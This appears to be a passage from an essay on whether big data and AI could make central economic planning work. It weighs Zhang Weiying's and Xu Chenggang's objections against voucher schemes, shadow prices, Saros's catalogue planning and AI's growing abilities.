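Zhang devotes a chapter of *Re-Understanding Entrepreneurship* (2024) to arguing that big data cannot replace entrepreneurs. In its central passage, which the blog Cafe Hayek quotes from Matthew Dale's English translation, he describes a planned economy run on big data as a paradox. He argues that big data comes from countless spontaneous actions by people in a market, so if everyone had to follow government decrees instead, "big data itself will disappear".

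Suppose Alibaba's records show that shoppers in a city bought 4,000 umbrellas. Each buyer could have bought a raincoat or kept the money, so the records are some evidence of what people prefer. If an authority instead assigned one umbrella to every household, the records would only show its own decision, and it would learn nothing from them about households' preferences.

"Disappear" is too strong, though, because factories would still record their output and warehouses their stocks. But planners would lose evidence of what people prefer. The economist Xu Chenggang made the same argument a little more carefully in 2018, saying that data on shoppers' choices stop being valid once the market is gone, unless technology and business also stop changing.

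This is a good objection to the strong reading of Ma, but not to the weak reading, which leaves markets in place. Xu himself expected AI trained on such data to help markets work well, and Mises Wire concedes that new technology may help Ma run his own companies.

### If shoppers can still choose

Zhu and He think the objection is correct but unfair to the newer proposals for planning, which keep some kind of market. They also recall an older answer from the American economist Fred Taylor, who argued in 1929 that planners could find out how much of each product people want as long as people stayed free to choose what to buy.

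Vouchers would reveal people's preferences. Suppose the state gives everyone 100 vouchers a month and charges 5 for an umbrella and 8 for a tent. Anyone who takes the umbrella gives up something else those 5 vouchers could have bought, so the choice shows that they prefer the umbrella. Mises thought that swaps of rations would reveal preferences in much the same way.

Surveys are weaker evidence. A Mises Wire article objects that questionnaires don't capture the preferences people demonstrate when they act, and someone can indeed tell a surveyor she wants both the umbrella and the tent without giving up anything. Planners could get better evidence from a trial, such as sending 500 umbrellas of a new kind to one city and counting how many people spend vouchers on them.

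So planners could get data from real choices without private companies. But an authority that accepts vouchers no longer decides who gets what, which is half of what a planned economy means. How much data it loses depends on how much else it takes over:

| Arrangement | Choices that still leave records | What planners can no longer observe |
|---|---|---|
| Rations for everything | Swaps between households, if legal | What shoppers would have chosen |
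| Vouchers spent in state shops | Shoppers' purchases | What factories would pay for steel, and which new products investors would back |
| A state platform with competing factories | Purchases by shoppers and factories | Little, as long as the factories stay free |

Wang and Li's proposal is close to the last row, so Zhang's paradox barely affects it as they describe it. Zhu and He still worry that the proposed state platforms would come to dominate the economy, and that the data would shrink along with the market.

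Xu raises a different problem, which also applies to hybrids. The quality of data depends on institutions, because people who don't trust the collector will hide things or lie. He says a basic cause of the famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of the late 1950s, was that information could not get through, and that the failure was institutional, not technical. Similarly, if the state platform sends next year's tents to the cities that ordered the most this year, every mayor has a reason to inflate the orders.

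### Steel without a steel market

Mises Wire considers all this secondary to the core problem, the lack of prices for inputs such as steel. It quotes the economist Joseph Salerno, who claimed that even someone with all the knowledge in the world could not allocate resources economically without competitive money prices.

That seems wrong, and a small example shows why. Planners have 100 units of steel and 150 of cloth. An umbrella takes one unit of each, and a tent takes one of steel and two of cloth. Shoppers will give 5 vouchers for an umbrella and 8 for a tent. The best plan is to make 50 of each, which shoppers value at 650 vouchers.

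With one more unit of steel, the planners could make 52 umbrellas and 49 tents, worth 652 vouchers. With one more unit of cloth instead, they could make 49 umbrellas and 51 tents, worth 653. So a unit of steel is worth 2 vouchers and a unit of cloth 3. These are the shadow prices that Lange had in mind, and the planners can use them to compare costs even though nobody has bought or sold any steel. A folding chair that takes two units of steel and one of cloth would use up 7 vouchers' worth of materials, so the planners should make it only if shoppers will give more than 7 vouchers for it.

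So Salerno's objection turns back into Hayek's question of how planners would learn the facts.

The objection is harder to answer for long-term investment. As Mises Wire points out, an entrepreneur compares input prices with the prices she *expects* the final products to fetch. A steelworks that opens today may still be supplying umbrella makers in thirty years, so the planners would need to know what shoppers will pay for umbrellas then. They can only forecast it, and people with the same data will make different forecasts. In a market, several companies can bet their own money on different forecasts, whereas a central planner would normally have to pick one.

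### Feedback other than prices

In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2019) thinks both sides focus too much on prices. A price works as a signal only because people already know how to respond to it. When tin becomes more expensive, a can manufacturer uses less of it because she is trying to make a profit and expects her competitors to do the same. People also learn a great deal from advertising, the press and reputation before any sale takes place. So Morozov asks whether other kinds of feedback, supported by other habits, could coordinate an economy.

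He mentions organ exchanges, which match donors with patients without prices. But he admits that matching gets harder with more people and more preferences, and harder still when people aren't sure what they want.

His most detailed example is a scheme by the American economist Daniel Saros, built around an online catalogue of everything on offer. At the start of each production cycle, consumers rank the products they want and say how many of each. Workers' councils use these requests to plan their output, then register the inputs they need. Consumers can still buy things they didn't request, but they get a bigger bonus if they stick to their requests. The councils set prices mainly to clear their stock, and workers' pay doesn't depend on sales.

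This answers part of Zhang's paradox, because the requests are data that people would create without a capitalist market. The data might not be very good, though. Someone who requested a tent in January and has lost interest in camping by June may buy it anyway to keep her bonus, and the catalogue will wrongly count her as satisfied. Resources such as steel are also a problem. Saros would have scientists assess how scarce they are, and concedes that these scientists and the system's administrators would play something of the old bureaucrats' role.

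Morozov doesn't defend the strong reading of Ma. He asks why the left should insist on central planning when a decentralised alternative might work. If he is right, there are more alternatives to markets than the calculation debate usually allowed for, but he doesn't recommend central planning, even with a lot of data.

### Products that do not exist yet

Xu shares Thornhill's doubt about new products, and adds that people don't know how much they want a new product until they see it. He concedes that planning could handle production and distribution if technology stopped changing worldwide and people made only what they had made before. Mises had conceded much the same about an unchanging economy.

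Zhang's favourite illustration is the Boston businessman Frederic Tudor, who shipped ice from New England to Martinique in 1806. The islanders didn't know what to do with it, the ice melted, and he lost about $4,500. In 1813 his creditors had him jailed. Three years later he was borrowing at 40% interest. The business began to make a profit about fifteen years after he had the idea, and he died very rich.

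Zhang explains such cases by dividing knowledge into hard and soft. People can pass on hard knowledge in words or numbers, but not soft knowledge, such as intuition and know-how. Soft knowledge is close to what others call tacit knowledge. Rational managers with the same goal and data will make the same choice, but entrepreneurs with the same data will disagree, and nobody can tell beforehand who is right. The majority is no guide either, according to *Understanding Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Cambridge University Press, 2024). For example, if Saros's catalogue had existed in Martinique, few people would have requested ice.

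Companies with plenty of data also miss new products. Zhang notes that IBM dominated large computers and then missed the market for smaller ones, though it had no less data than the newcomers. Zhu and He repeat the point that, going by the data, China Mobile or China Telecom should have invented the messaging app WeChat, but Tencent did. More recently, Google had enormous amounts of data, and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but it was OpenAI that released ChatGPT.

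The best reply is that planners can experiment too. Tudor's first voyage was effectively a trial, and an official who sent the same ship would have learned the same things. But once the ice had melted, Tudor could keep asking lenders until one agreed, whereas the official would have to justify a second publicly funded ship to his superiors. Cottrell and Cockshott would let an inventor refused by one funding agency apply to another. Tudor might have needed ten agencies, and planning becomes less central as more agencies have their own budgets.

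Zhang chose Tudor as his example with hindsight. Plenty of people with equally odd ideas must have gone to debtors' prison and stayed poor. Tudor's story is good evidence that data could not have picked him out beforehand, but it is much weaker evidence that entrepreneurs usually judge well.

### Who would bother to invent?

Xu's other argument about innovation concerns incentives. Inventors often lack money and get it from venture capitalists, who invest in risky young companies for a share of the profits. Xu thinks neither a central plan nor a bank could replace venture capitalists, because nobody knows what an invention will be worth and somebody has to bear the loss if it fails. He also claims that every technological revolution has come from markets and private enterprise.

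The last claim is an exaggeration. Zhu and He point out that the American military built the early internet and the government then guided its move into the market. In the 2016 debate, Lin argued that governments should help the first innovators, because they take big risks and may not get the rewards. Tudor, for example, went to prison before his business succeeded, while the many people who imitated it did not have to.

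But these are arguments for a state that supports innovation within a market. On the strong reading, officials would make all the funding decisions, and their own incentives would matter. Zhang argued in 2016 that the safest choice for a local official is to follow the central government's lead, and that this had led China to build too many solar panel factories.

Automation might remove some of the difficulty, since Xu accepts that a factory without workers has no one to motivate. But someone would still have to set the factory's targets, and machines given the targets at Latsis's tile company would have smashed nearly perfect tiles even faster than the workers did.

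### Xu's limits on machines, eight years later

Several of Xu's objections relied on claims about what machines could not do, and some of these were doubtful even in 2018. He said that wineries needed panels of tasters because nobody could build a sensor for smell. But companies had sold "electronic noses", which identify odours with arrays of chemical sensors, since the 1990s. Machine-learning models can now also predict from a molecule's structure how people will describe its smell. Xu's claim that no instrument measures how much a person enjoys the wine is more defensible.

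He also argued that machines could never learn intuition, because it leaves no data, and that they could only imitate what people had done in familiar situations. But AlphaGo Zero had already reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. By 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Whether or not this ability counts as intuition, it isn't imitation of the past. Xu also thought designers had to give each machine one narrow goal, but a language model can take on a new task from a few sentences of instructions.

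Picking start-ups may be harder for machines to learn than playing games or proving theorems, which give clear results quickly. An investor may wait ten years to find out whether she was right. That delay makes training slow, but it doesn't support Xu's claim that a machine could never pick start-ups.

AI also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. Zhang says that soft knowledge can't be effectively copied. But a trained neural network can have skills that nobody can write down as rules, and anyone with the file can copy it. If a machine in one steelworks learns to recognise a worn furnace, a thousand others can have the same skill that day. This could make the planner's recipes for steel and electricity much more accurate.

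Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang (2023) object in *The Micro-foundation of the Digital Economy* that data have no value until an entrepreneur, guided by prices, judges what to do with them. A clothes seller on Taobao, for example, needs to know what she pays for a dress, what she can sell it for and what rival shops are doing, but not how much cloth went into it. Zhu and Wang accuse He Da'an and Yang of leaving out both prices and judgement, though they overstate how hopeful the pair were about planning.

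Part of this argument depends on the human mind being special. Zhu and Wang use Hayek's theory that the brain makes sense of each new stimulus by linking it with earlier ones, so two people can draw different lessons from the same figures. But neural networks also learn by forming links, and two of them can produce different outputs from the same figures. Zhu and Wang add, following Mises, that nobody can explain how outside events produce a person's thoughts, so nobody can calculate what people will do. But Alibaba can forecast umbrella sales fairly well without explaining anyone's thoughts.

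Their better point is the distinction between technical and economic efficiency. A method is technically efficient if it achieves one party's goal well, while an economy is economically efficient if it fits together the goals of many people who want different things. Xu makes a similar point when he says that AI could run a company, whose goal is profit, but not a national economy, whose goal is everyone's welfare. A more capable machine doesn't help much here, because somebody still has to decide how much one person's umbrella counts against another person's tent. Markets settle this by what people can pay, which favours the rich. A planner could give everyone the same number of vouchers, which many people would think fairer, but that would be a political choice that purchase data couldn't settle.
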